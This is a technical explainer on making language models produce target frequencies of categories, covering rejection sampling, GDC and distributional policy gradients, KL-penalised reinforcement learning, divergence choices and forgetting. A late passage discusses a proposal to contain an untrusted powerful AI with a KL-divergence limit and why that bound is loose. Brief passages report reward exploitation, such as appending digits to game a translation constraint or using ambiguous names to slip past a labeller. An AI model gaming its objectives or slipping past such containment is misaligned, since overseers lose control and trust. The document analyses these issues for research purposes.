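| First token | Base probability | Chance of a woman after it | Expected weight after it | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.60 | 0% | 0.540 | 0.324 |
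| She | 0.05 | 100% | 6.757 | 0.338 |
| The | 0.35 | 6.9% | 0.966 | 0.338 |

"The" keeps almost the same probability because it carries little information about gender. The correction for texts that start with "The" comes later, when a word such as "actress" reveals the gender, and 48% of them end up being about women. After "She", the expected weight stays at 6.757, so every later factor is 1 and the rest of the biography is sampled from the base model unchanged.

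### Why forcing the token frequencies doesn't work

If "The" keeps its probability of 0.35 and "He" and "She" get 0.325 each, only 35% of the biographies are about women, because those that open with "The" are still mostly about men. Raising "She" to 0.476 and lowering "He" to 0.174 brings the share to 50%, but the KL divergence is then 0.86 nats instead of 0.65, and a biography that opens with "The" is still about a woman only 6.9% of the time.

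Programs that force a model to produce valid computer code or data files have a similar problem. They usually block every token that would immediately break the format and rescale the remaining probabilities. Suppose a model writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and "BB" is forbidden. The allowed distribution closest to the model's original one gives AA, AB and BA a third each. Blocking gives AA and AB a quarter each and BA a half, because the model still starts with B half the time and must then write A.

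*AdapTrack* (2025) derives the general formula for this distortion. Blocking divides a text's probability by the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step. Two valid texts usually have different totals, so their relative probabilities change. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that blocking may also never produce a valid text. For example, a model can keep opening brackets, each of which is allowed, and reach the length limit without closing any.

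### Estimating the expected weight

The exact rule requires $h$ for every possible next token, and each value is an average over all possible continuations. Estimating these values by having the base model finish the text many times from each candidate token would take far more computation than rejection sampling, so practical methods use estimates that require less.

One option is to train a second network to predict the result from an unfinished text. For the biographies, it would estimate the chance that the finished text will be about a woman. Two earlier methods, FUDGE and NADO, trained such predictors for strict constraints, but they need new training for each new type of constraint, as Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) note in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*.

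Zhang and colleagues instead train a hidden Markov model on texts generated by the language model. This much simpler model moves between hidden states, each with its own word probabilities, so the chance that required words will still appear can be calculated exactly. The same hidden Markov model works for any list of words, and every finished text contains the required words. The probabilities are still approximate, because they are calculated for the simpler model rather than the original. The approach would suit a labeller based on word lists but not one based on a neural network.

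Ahmed and colleagues designed a method for neural classifiers that drafts one continuation for each likely next token, scores it with the classifier, and uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the average score of similar continuations. They tested it on Llama-3.2 (1B) with 400 prompts and ten outputs per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one toxic output fell from 37% to 0.25%, while picking the least toxic of several complete drafts reduced it only to 2.75%. In these tests, the method pushed an attribute as far as possible in one direction, so the results don't show whether it could hit a target of 50%.

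Measuring only the target frequency can miss errors in these estimates. Suppose the predictor puts the chance that a biography opening with "The" is about a woman at 20% instead of 6.9%, but makes no mistakes later. The share of women is still 49.5%, but 49% of the biographies now open with "The" instead of 34%.

*Sequential Monte Carlo* can correct such errors. It generates many texts in parallel, and after each token it copies the promising ones and drops the others, according to the estimated weights. At the last token it uses the true weights. If the estimates are poor, the method needs more texts, but the result still approaches the closest distribution as the number of texts grows. Zhao and colleagues train a network to supply the estimates. *Sample What You Say* (2026) notes that such methods can sample from distributions defined by constraints, such as a requirement that a stated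 fraction of outputs have some attribute.

With few parallel texts, the bias is similar to that of a small weighted pool. Repeated copying can also leave many finished texts with the same opening, so they are not independent outputs. Better estimates reduce both problems. Dang and colleagues combined a hidden Markov model with the required format's rules, and their sampler came close to the target distribution with far fewer parallel texts than a sampler that only blocked invalid tokens.

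### When sampling-time methods are suitable

The choice of method depends on how much access there is to the model. Two methods, rejection sampling from the base model and drawing the category first, need only finished texts and a labeller, so they work with a commercial model whose probabilities are hidden. Quasi-rejection sampling with a separate proposal needs the probability of each draft under both the base model and the proposal. Reweighting individual tokens needs the next-token probabilities at every step.

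For a fixed set of outputs, such as artificial patient records, exactness usually matters more than speed. Producing 500 biographies takes about 3,400 drafts, but nobody has to wait for any particular biography. In a chatbot, the reader can't see a response until the sampler has accepted it. Generating several drafts at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Token-by-token methods can show the text as the model generates it, but their output distribution is only approximate.

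Rejection sampling uses compute on extra drafts for as long as the model is in service. A service that delivers a million biographies a day would have to write and discard about 5.8 million more. If the category had a base frequency of 0.1% and a target of 50%, it would have to discard 499 million. At that scale, it is worth using a lot of compute to train the model once so that it needs only one draft per output.

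## Training a model towards the computed distribution

Khalifa and colleagues trained GPT-2 towards the closest distribution using a procedure they call *Generation with Distributional Control*, or GDC. They describe it as the first to handle both pointwise and distributional constraints on a language model. GDC first uses a sample of the base model's texts to compute $\lambda$, which defines the closest distribution $p$. It then trains a copy of the base model until the copy's distribution, $\pi$, approximates $p$. After training, the service no longer needs a labeller.

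### The training update

Ordinary fine-tuning raises the average log-probability that a model gives to a set of example texts. If the examples are draws from the closest distribution, this minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, which is what we want. For the biographies, rejection sampling can supply such examples at a cost of 6.8 drafts each. For a rare category it might take hundreds of drafts each, so GDC trains on drafts from some other distribution $q$, the proposal, and weights them to correct for the difference:

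$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$ is the direction in which to change them to make the text $x$ more likely. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman proposed this method in 2019 under the name *distributional policy gradient*, or DPG ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training). GDC repeats four steps:

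1. Draw a text $x$ from the proposal $q$, which is the base model at the start.
2. Compute the weight $P(x)/q(x)$, where $P(x)=a(x)\,e^{\lambda\cdot\phi(x)}$.
3. Update the parameters by $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$, where $\eta$ sets the step size.
4. From time to time, estimate whether $\pi$ is closer to $p$ than $q$ is. If so, replace $q$ with a copy of $\pi$.

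While the proposal is still the base model, $a(x)$ and $q(x)$ cancel in step 2. A biography of a woman then has a weight of 12.5 and any other biography a weight of 1. Biographies of women make up only 7.4% of the drafts, but their larger weight gives them half of the total influence on the model.

Step 4 reduces the number of drafts wasted by unequal weights. With the base model as the proposal, 1,000 drafts are worth about 274 direct draws from the closest distribution. Once the model writes about women 25% of the time, 1,000 of its drafts are worth about 750. Khalifa and colleagues tested the step by requiring every text to contain a chosen word ("US", "Paris" or "Vampire"). Training was much slower with a fixed proposal, and the difference was larger for rarer words. About one GPT-2 text in 10,000 contains "Vampire", so a batch of 2,048 drafts has an 81% chance of containing no text with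 nonzero weight.

As the proposal changes, the model's probabilities drift for individual texts as well as for categories, so the weights start to vary within a category too. If the logarithm of $p/q$ had a standard deviation of 0.1 per token, independently from token to token, the effective sample size would fall by about a third over 40 tokens, the length of the biographies in these experiments, and by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 tokens. The method is therefore much easier to use on short texts than on long ones.

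### The normalising constant

$P(x)$ sums to $Z$ over all texts rather than to 1, so it is not a probability. $Z$ is the average of $P(x)/q(x)$ over texts drawn from any proposal $q$ that can produce everything $p$ can, so we can estimate it from the drafts. For the biographies, $Z$ is $0.926\times1+0.074\times12.5$, or 1.85. Dividing the weights of 12.5 and 1 by 1.85 gives 6.76 and 0.54, as before.

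Leaving $Z$ out of step 3 does no harm, because it changes the size of every update by the same factor. Step 4 does need it:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)=-\log Z+\frac1Z\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\Big[\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\log\frac{P(x)}{\pi(x)}\Big].$$

The true $Z$ doesn't depend on the proposal, so it stays the same throughout training. Khalifa and colleagues could therefore average their estimates over the whole run, with later estimates being more precise because the proposal had improved.

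### What the first experiments achieved

The base model was the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, further trained on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies. The proportion of female pronouns in a biography determined whether it counted as being about a woman, and word lists identified the fields. The longest training run took about 72 hours on two graphics processors.

| Request | Category | Base frequency | Target | After training |
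|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.7% |
| Four fields at once | Science | 1.5% | 40% | 20.1% |
| | Art | about 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| | Business and politics | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| | Sport | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |
| Sport only, half women | Sport | 17.5% | 100% | 92.9% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 31.9% |
| Art only, half women | Art | 11.4% | 100% | 88.6% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 36.6% |
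| Business only, half women | Business and politics | 10.1% | 100% | 82.4% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 37.7% |
| Science only, half women | Science | 1.2% | 100% | 74.7% |
| | Women | 7.4% | 50% | 28.8% |

(The paper's main text gives 35.6% for the first result, but its results table and its appendix both give 36.7%.)

Every frequency moved in the right direction, and the two that had to fall ended close to their targets. Categories that started out rare ended further below their targets. In the four requests for a single field, the final shares were in the same order as the base frequencies, from sport at the top to science at the bottom. The request for four fields was also harder to meet because it allowed almost no one outside those fields.

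### Why the model missed its targets

The loose tolerance in fitting $\lambda$ allowed the fit to stop at 40%, which could explain up to about 10 of the 13.3 missing points for women, but the rest must have another cause.

Part of the answer is that the training objective is not very sensitive to the frequency. Suppose the trained model got everything right except that it wrote about women 36.7% of the time. Its divergence from a closest distribution with 50% women would be

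$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.367}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.633}\approx0.037\ \text{nats}.$$

This divergence starts at 0.65 nats, so training that reduced it to 0.037 nats would have removed 94% of it while leaving a quarter of the target unmet. Spread over 40 tokens, the remainder is less than 0.001 nats per token, and ordinary noise in the probabilities of other words can easily hide an error that small. Smith and colleagues later addressed this with a training objective that penalises the squared gap between the model's frequencies and their targets, as well as any movement away from the base model.

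The network may also be unable to represent the target accurately. To test this without importance weights, Khalifa and colleagues drew a million texts from GPT-2, which took about 48 hours, and kept the 4,600 that contained "amazing". They fine-tuned GPT-2 on most of these and held back 500. When the model predicted the held-back texts best, only 56% of its own outputs contained the word. Further training raised the share, but only as the model began to memorise its examples. They take this as a hint that some constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the base model. However, the result may be due more to the small training set of 4,100 texts than to a limit of the network. The gender of a biography's subject should be easier to learn, because a name or pronoun usually determines it early in the text.

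The sampling method may also have lowered the measured share of women. Khalifa and colleagues measured the base frequency with nucleus sampling, which at each step discards the least likely tokens that together hold about 10% of the probability. This tends to remove minority choices. For example, if "she" has a probability of 8% and "he" has 92%, nucleus sampling never produces "she". If they measured the trained model in the same way, its true share of women could be higher than 36.7%.

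### Reducing the noise with a baseline

All the weights in step 3 are positive, so each update makes the sampled text more likely, even if it is already too common. Biographies of men become rarer only because the updates for biographies of women are larger. This works on average but makes individual updates noisy. Even a model that matched the closest distribution perfectly would keep moving towards whichever texts it happened to sample.

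In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) borrowed a remedy from reinforcement learning, which is to subtract a constant, called a *baseline*, from the weight. If the model generates its own training texts, the baseline is $Z$, and the update uses $P(x)/\pi(x)-Z$. In the first updates for the biographies, the weights after division by $Z$ are $+5.76$ for biographies of women and $-0.46$ for all others. Once the model reaches the closest distribution, all the weights are zero and the updates stop.

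Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update. A model's probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x)$ over its own outputs is zero, and so is any constant times that average. When the samples come from a separate proposal $q$, the term to subtract becomes $Z\,\pi(x)/q(x)$.

The baseline helped most with small batches. In a test that required the word "amazing", training with the baseline and batches of 256 texts took a million samples to get the word into 50% of outputs. With the baseline and batches of 2,048, it took four million. Without the baseline, training with batches of 256 never reached 50%. Korbak and colleagues also found that the baseline reduced noise when training towards frequency targets. However, a baseline cannot correct an inaccurate $\lambda$ or make a network fit a target it cannot represent.

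### Training on many prompts

When a model responds to prompts, each prompt $c$ has its own closest distribution and normalising constant $Z_c$. *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) extends DPG to this case. For each prompt in a batch, the method draws several responses, averages their weights to estimate $Z_c$, and divides each weight by that estimate.

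Here the division matters. Suppose the constraint is pointwise, and the base model meets it in 50% of its responses to one prompt and 0.5% of its responses to another. These percentages are then the two values of $Z_c$. Without the division, the easy prompt would have 100 times as much influence on training as the hard one. The estimates can be poor, however. If none of the sampled responses to a prompt meets the constraint, all its weights are zero, and the model learns nothing from that prompt in that round. (Some of the researchers behind these methods have also released an open-source toolkit for them, called disco.)

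### The link with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the base model. Korbak and colleagues show that this is distribution matching as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,a)=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p_\beta),\qquad p_\beta(x)=\frac{a(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

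Only the last divergence depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=p_\beta$. If the reward is $\lambda\cdot\phi(x)$ and $\beta$ is 1, $p_\beta$ is the closest distribution. For the biographies, the reward is 2.53 for each biography of a woman and 0 for any other.

With a reward of 1 instead, the result depends on the penalty:

| Penalty weight β | Share of women at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11.6% |
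| 1 | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 37.1% |
| 0.396 | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 92.2% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% |

Tuning $\beta$ by trial and error could thus reach 50%, but computing $\lambda$ gives the answer directly. Without a penalty, any model that writes only about women is optimal, including one that repeats a single biography.

A theorem by Korbak and colleagues shows that the KL-penalised method can express frequency targets if someone computes the reward first. They nevertheless state that reward maximisation cannot express such targets, and they left the KL-penalised method out of their experiments on them. Smith and colleagues later used the KL-penalised objective in one of their methods.

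Using the same reward for every prompt leads to the pooled solution. In the example with lawyers and teachers, that reward is $\ln 1.74$, or 0.55, for each woman. Getting equal numbers of women and men for each prompt would require a reward of 1.52 for each woman lawyer and −0.41 for each woman teacher.

GDC does not treat its weight, $P(x)/\pi(x)$, as a reward to maximise, because the weight averages $Z$ over the outputs of any model that can produce all the texts. A text's weight falls as the model makes that text more common, which stops any one text from dominating the outputs. If $P(x)$ itself were the reward, it would not fall, and the model would maximise it by repeating the text with the highest $P(x)$. That is why one of the rival methods in the "very positive" test produced only a single sentence.

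### Coverage and precision

GDC minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, with the target first, whereas KL-penalised reinforcement learning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, with the trained model first. When the model cannot match the target exactly, the order determines which errors it makes. Suppose every biography must be about a scientist:

| Error in the trained model | Target first | Trained model first |
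|---|---|---|
| One biography in ten is about someone else | 0.11 nats | infinite |
| All are about scientists, but half of the target's texts (by probability) never appear | infinite | 0.69 nats |

Training favours *coverage* (the model can still produce everything the target can) if the target comes first in the divergence, and *precision* (few outputs break the constraint) if the trained model comes first. A target of 50% women doesn't rule out any text, so no biography causes an infinite penalty for imprecision, but the order still affects how well the model preserves rare kinds of biography.

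Other divergences fall between these two. *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) extended DPG to any f-divergence. The researchers found that none was best for every purpose, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, gave a good balance and often did much better than KL divergence with the target first.

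Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, used a family of divergences with an adjustable parameter $\alpha$. Before some practical adjustments, the training signal for a text is

$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{p(x)}{\pi(x)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1\right].$$

At $\alpha=0$ this is GDC's normalised weight with the baseline subtracted, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes $\log(p/\pi)$.

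| Probability under the target, relative to the trained model | α = 0 (target first) | α = 0.5 | α → 1 (trained model first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 99 | 18 | 4.6 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One hundredth | −0.99 | −1.8 | −4.6 |
| Zero | −1 | −2 | −∞ |

A low $\alpha$ gives a very strong signal to restore texts that the model has neglected, and a high one gives a stronger signal to remove texts that it should not produce. (The parameter has no standard direction. In *APO* (2025), $\alpha$ approaching 1 puts the target first.)

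Kruszewski and colleagues applied this to mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check each proof. Their target was the base model's distribution with all incorrect proofs removed, which is the closest distribution to the base model in which every proof is correct. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 problems and tested it on 200 others. They measured precision as the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and coverage as the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does.

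Standard reinforcement learning made single attempts much more successful, but the base model solved more problems when both had 16 attempts at each. On one problem, the model trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, wrote the same proof 16 times. Training with $\alpha=0.25$ gave the highest coverage of all the methods tested and still improved precision over the base model. Training with $\alpha$ at 0.995 or above matched the precision of reinforcement learning and usually gave somewhat better coverage.

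Kruszewski and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence, not the target. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) also describes the divergence as an overlooked but central factor in preventing this loss. The Lean results only partly support this conclusion, because most of the reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty and so differed from the new method in more than the divergence. GRPO with a strong KL penalty also kept most hard problems solvable, though its coverage was lower than that of the new method with $\alpha=0.25$. All the results come from one base model and one task. A low $\alpha$ also made training unstable until Kruszewski and colleagues capped the largest signals, and a cap weakens the correction for the texts that the model most underproduces.

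### Whether closeness to the base model has value

In 2022, Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued that the KL penalty, which many researchers saw as a practical trick to stop a model from degenerating, is justified by Bayesian inference. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then normalises. In the formula for $p_\beta$, the base model $a(x)$ is the prior, $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ serves as the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior. Training with the penalty is then *variational inference*, the search for the best approximation to a posterior within a limited family of distributions.

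This view separates choosing a target distribution from choosing a method to approximate it, so we can check the target before training. We can draw samples from the target by rejection sampling and read them, and if they are bad, the target is wrong. If the samples are good but the trained model's outputs are bad, the problem is in the training.

The Bayesian reading fits frequency targets less well than it fits some other rewards. The factor of 12.5 for biographies of women is chosen to bring their share to 50%, and does not come from an observation. The conditional limit theorem gives a more natural reading, in which the evidence is that a large batch of the base model's outputs happened to meet the target.

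Some AI researchers accepted the mathematics but rejected the idea that staying close to the original model is valuable in itself. They argued that in most uses a model should converge on the output that looks best, not choose at random. Someone who wants ten varied outputs should reward variety directly, for example by giving an output less credit the more it resembles the previous ones. They saw staying close to a distribution learned from web text as a hack in place of an objective nobody has written down yet. The penalty for moving away from that distribution would still be useful in training, because it keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than the reward can keep up.

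One reply was that people may never be able to give reliable feedback on complex questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth. In that case, keeping the model close to existing data limits how far it can exploit errors in the feedback. Another reply was that the answer depends on what the model is for. A system that takes actions should choose the best one, but there is a reason to keep the learned distribution in a system meant to predict the world or represent a range of texts.

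Frequency targets belong to the second kind of use, but the objection still applies to everything the targets leave out. Rewarding every desired kind of variety would require a complete list of them, and closeness to the base model is a substitute for rewarding the kinds nobody has listed. That substitute is only as good as the base model's other frequencies, and the model that wrote about women 7.4% of the time may be just as skewed in ways nobody has measured.

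## What else changes when the frequencies change

Raising the share of women in the biographies from 7.4% to 50% also changes the output in other ways. Some of these changes occur even in the closest distribution that meets the target. If a smaller share of the women's biographies than of the men's is about sport, sport has to become rarer, and we can calculate by how much before changing the model. Other changes occur because a trained model only approximates the closest distribution. We call this gap *training error*. Training on one set of prompts can also change the responses to prompts outside that set, which we call *spillover*.

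Rejection sampling from the base model causes no training error or spillover because it does not change the model. Prompts without a target get the same kind of response as before.

### What the closest distribution guarantees

The weights for the biographies are 6.76 and 0.54, so the frequency of any kind of text changes by a factor between those two numbers. Biographies of women scientists, for example, rise from 0.14% to 0.95% of the total. No kind of text disappears, and very rare kinds stay rare.

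We can also calculate each change exactly. Suppose a share $s_w$ of the biographies of women and a share $s_m$ of the other biographies have some property. Its frequency is $0.074\,s_w+0.926\,s_m$ under the base model and $0.5\,s_w+0.5\,s_m$ under the closest distribution, so the change is

$$0.426\,(s_w-s_m).$$

The difference in brackets cannot exceed 1, so no frequency changes by more than 42.6 percentage points. Only a property that all the biographies of women have and no others do (or the reverse) changes by that much. A property that is equally common in both groups doesn't change. In the invented sport example, the difference is 10 points, so the frequency of sport falls by 4.3 points. The formula also works for averages. If the biographies of women are on average four words shorter than the others, the average length of all biographies falls by 1.7 words. For a different target,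 the change in that category's frequency replaces 0.426.

Some of the properties that become more common may be harmful. Suppose one in 1,000 of the base model's biographies of women dwells on the subject's looks, and no other biographies do. Raising the share of biographies about women from 7.4% to 50% then increases the number of such biographies per million from 74 to 500. The model is no more likely than before to do this when it writes about a woman, but readers come across it almost seven times as often. A further constraint ruling out these passages would add only about 0.0005 nats to the KL divergence, but it can be included only if someone anticipates the problem.

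The guarantee weakens as the weights grow. Raising a category from 0.1% to 50% gives it a weight of 500, so a kind of text that appeared once in a million outputs can appear once in 2,000. Reading many of the base model's outputs in the rare category is worthwhile before setting such a target, because texts like them will make up half of the adjusted model's outputs.

### Why a small KL divergence guarantees less

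The closest distribution for the biographies has a KL divergence of 0.647 nats from the base model. Other distributions with the same divergence can do much stranger things, because a limit on the divergence is not a limit on the weights. To see how common such a distribution could make some kind of text, we sort all texts into that kind and the rest. By the chain rule, the divergence between the frequencies of these two groups is at most the full divergence. If the kind has a base frequency of $\varepsilon$ and a new frequency of $q$, then

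$$q\ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\varepsilon}\;\le\;0.647.$$

The table gives the largest $q$ that this allows, next to the limit set by the weight of 6.76.

| Base frequency of some kind of text | Highest frequency under the closest distribution | Highest frequency under any distribution with a divergence of 0.647 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.8% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.68% | 16% |
| One in a million | 6.8 in a million | 6.4% |
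| One in a trillion | 6.8 in a trillion | 2.8% |

The distributions in the last column need not meet the target of 50% women, but the problem remains even if they do. A trained model that meets the target and has a divergence of 0.747 nats from the base model has a divergence of 0.1 nats from the closest distribution. This allows a text with a probability of one in a million under the closest distribution to make up 1.2% of the trained model's output.

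The same weakness affects a proposal for limiting the harm from a powerful AI system. The forum post *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* suggests running an untrusted model alongside a weaker one believed to be harmless. At each step, a program mixes their next-token probabilities, keeping the mixture's KL divergence from the harmless model below a limit. The models affect the world only through their output, so the probabilities of later events cannot diverge by more than the outputs do. This bounds the chance of a catastrophe, but the post concedes that the bound is very loose compared with the harmless model's own chance of causing one. A reader's comment points out that if the harmless model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone, the penalty for a stabbing is only the logarithm of a trillion, about 28 nats.

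The commenter's remedy was to let the untrusted model choose only among the actions that make up the most likely 98% of the harmless model's behaviour. For biographies, a rule like this would remove the rarest kinds, whereas a limit on the weights keeps them possible but rare. The post also compares its scheme to a *quantilizer*, a system that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted system's actions. If that fraction is a tenth, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted system, which is the same kind of guarantee as the factor of 6.76.

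For a trained model, the KL divergence is often the only thing we can measure over all outputs at once. By Pinsker's inequality, if the trained model's divergence from the closest distribution is $\delta$, no frequency differs between them by more than $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. For example, a divergence of 0.037 nats allows a difference of up to 13.6 percentage points. This limit is of little use for long texts, because a divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 2 nats over 200 tokens, which allows a difference of up to 100 points.

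### Training error in pictures, proteins and stories

Training clearly did damage in the case of Smith and colleagues' wild-animal pictures. Before training, the labeller labelled about 0.3% of the pictures "none". Because "none" shared a target with cheetahs, its weight was 0.93, so the closest distribution would have kept it at about 0.3%. After training it was 8.3%, or 26 times as much. Even foxes, which had the largest weight, should have become only 6.5 times as common. The extra pictures of cats and dogs therefore came from the training, not the targets.

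Training also produced pictures that blended several animals. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, rose from 15.9 to 21.0. Smith and colleagues compared the trained model's images with real photographs reweighted to give each animal an equal share, so the new mix of animals does not explain the rise.

They also adjusted two models that design protein structures, Genie2 and ESM3, so that coiled and flat segments would occur about as often as in natural proteins. A design counted as a failure if software couldn't find an amino-acid sequence that would fold into nearly the same shape. Genie2's mix of structures came almost five times closer to that of natural proteins, but its failure rate rose to 14%. ESM3 already failed often and did so slightly more after training. Designs failed far more often with the usual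 way to get more variety, adding noise during sampling, which gave Genie2 a failure rate of 74%.

Some of the extra failures may be present even in the closest distribution that meets the target frequencies. If designs with many flat segments already fail more often under the base model, making them more common raises the overall failure rate even without any training error. Comparing failure rates before and after training for designs of the same type would show how much of the rise is due to training error.

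The children's stories seem to have degraded less. Smith and colleagues measured the symmetric KL divergence, which adds the divergences in both orders, averaged over the eight professions used in training. It stayed below 1.7 nats even for the model with the lightest penalty on moving away from the base model. They express this as less than 0.01 nats per token, but the change in whole stories is what matters to readers. Whether 1.7 nats is a lot depends on the targets. Balancing a profession that starts with 18% women requires about 0.5 nats by this measure, and one that starts with 2% requires about 1.9. Only divergence beyond that of the closest distribution that meets the targets indicates training error.

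They also report no loss of quality in the example stories, and print four from before training and four from after. In the later stories, the doctor and the lawyer, who were both called Ben before, are both called Sam. Sam can be a man's or a woman's name, and neither story's second sentence begins with a pronoun, so the labelling rule has to use the name. If the software treats Sam as unclear, both stories score 0, even though both later call Sam "he". Four stories are too few to prove anything, but using ambiguous names would be one way to exploit a target that doesn't specify the share of unclear stories.

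### Prompts that training did not cover

Smith and colleagues tested six more professions that they had left out of training, using 2,048 stories per profession from each of five training runs. The imbalance between women and men became significantly smaller for four professions and larger for the other two.

One possible explanation is that the model learned to write about women more often in general. Raising the share of women among lawyers from 18% to 50% multiplies the odds that a lawyer is a woman by 4.6. The same factor would bring a profession that starts with 20% women close to balance, but it would take a balanced one to 82%. Smith and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, balancing some professions may not balance the rest.

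Jiang and colleagues had more success with new occupations. They used *steering tokens*, special first tokens that fix the category of the text after them. They trained the models on British occupations and tested them on American ones, though the caption of their results table mentions UK data instead. With equal targets for women and men, two Qwen models had average errors of 5.0 and 6.1 percentage points, about as low as for occupations seen in training. Two Llama models had errors of 13.4 and 12.0 points, compared with 10.1 and 8.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. Without training, the errors on American occupations were between 27 and 36 points, so even the Llama models kept more than half of the improvement.

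With real-world targets, all four models had errors between 7.8 and 9.5 points on new occupations. A general increase in writing about women cannot explain this, because each occupation has a different target. The models may be using information they already contained about who does which job.

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether training had damaged unrelated abilities, using tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), resistance to common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and instruction following (IFEval).

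| Test | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after | Qwen2.5-1.5B before | Qwen2.5-1.5B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 26.9 | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.4 | 81.1 | 62.3 | 62.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 59.4 | 60.0 | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| IFEval | 67.6 | 65.2 | 42.9 | 42.2 |

The scores hardly moved, but the MMLU result is not useful evidence. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the models scored close to that before training, which left almost no room for their scores to fall. A model that solves 81% of the mathematics problems should also score much higher on MMLU, which suggests that the test was run incorrectly. The largest change for the bigger model was a drop of 2.4 points on IFEval. This is only slightly more than the standard error of a test with about 540 prompts, so it may be noise.

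The other three tests show that the models can still reason and follow instructions, but none of them is about people or occupations, where spillover is most likely. A model could get the same scores and still make a lawyer a woman when the user asked for a man.

### Forgetting

Researchers call the loss of earlier abilities during further training *catastrophic forgetting*. Plain reinforcement learning can make a model collapse onto a single text, which Korbak and colleagues count as an example.

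*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* describes a less extreme case in translation. The base model, a small version of Google's T5, had to write number words as digits when translating from English into French, for example "two" as "2" instead of "deux". At first, only 0.6% of its translations did so. Training towards the closest distribution for each sentence raised the share to about 70%, with almost no loss in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Some loss was unavoidable because the human translators had hardly ever used digits.

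Plain reinforcement learning also met the constraint more often, but only by adding all the digits to the end of each translation, and the model's BLEU score collapsed. Adding a KL penalty kept the model so close to the base model that it failed to learn the constraint.

Removing one kind of output can also damage others. Filtering unwanted content out of fine-tuning text also removes whatever tends to appear alongside it. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on detoxified text made a model worse at predicting text, especially text that mentions minority groups. The paper defines a *minimal targeted update* as the distribution closest to the original model's that never produces the unwanted outputs.

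Targeted Negative Training starts by marking unwanted words in the base model's own outputs. At a marked word, the training target is the base model's next-token probabilities with that word removed and the others rescaled. Everywhere else, the target is the base model's unchanged probabilities. The result has the same distortion as blocking invalid tokens during sampling, so it is not quite the distribution over complete texts that avoids the unwanted words while staying closest to the base model.

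In one experiment, a T5 model wrote replies to online comments, and a classifier found toxic language in 8.2% of them. The researchers compared versions of the model that cut the number of toxic replies by at least three quarters. Unlikelihood training, a rival method, lowers the probability of the marked words without specifying which words should replace them. It left 20% of the replies unchanged and inserted 1,122 stray pairs of question marks, compared with four in the original replies. The best versions of Targeted Negative Training left about 40% of the replies unchanged and had three stray pairs.

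This is a large improvement, but about 60% of the replies still changed, even though only 8% contained anything toxic. The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, on removing invented facts from summaries. When both methods reduced invented facts by the same amount, the new method's summaries were more fluent than those from unlikelihood training but no closer to the originals.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting. They took a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, and trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones. They accepted any even digit as a correct answer for an even number, so many different distributions over answers were equally correct. The further the network's answers about digits moved from its original ones, measured by KL divergence, the more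 it forgot about clothing. A simple curve relating the two explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The distance the network's parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

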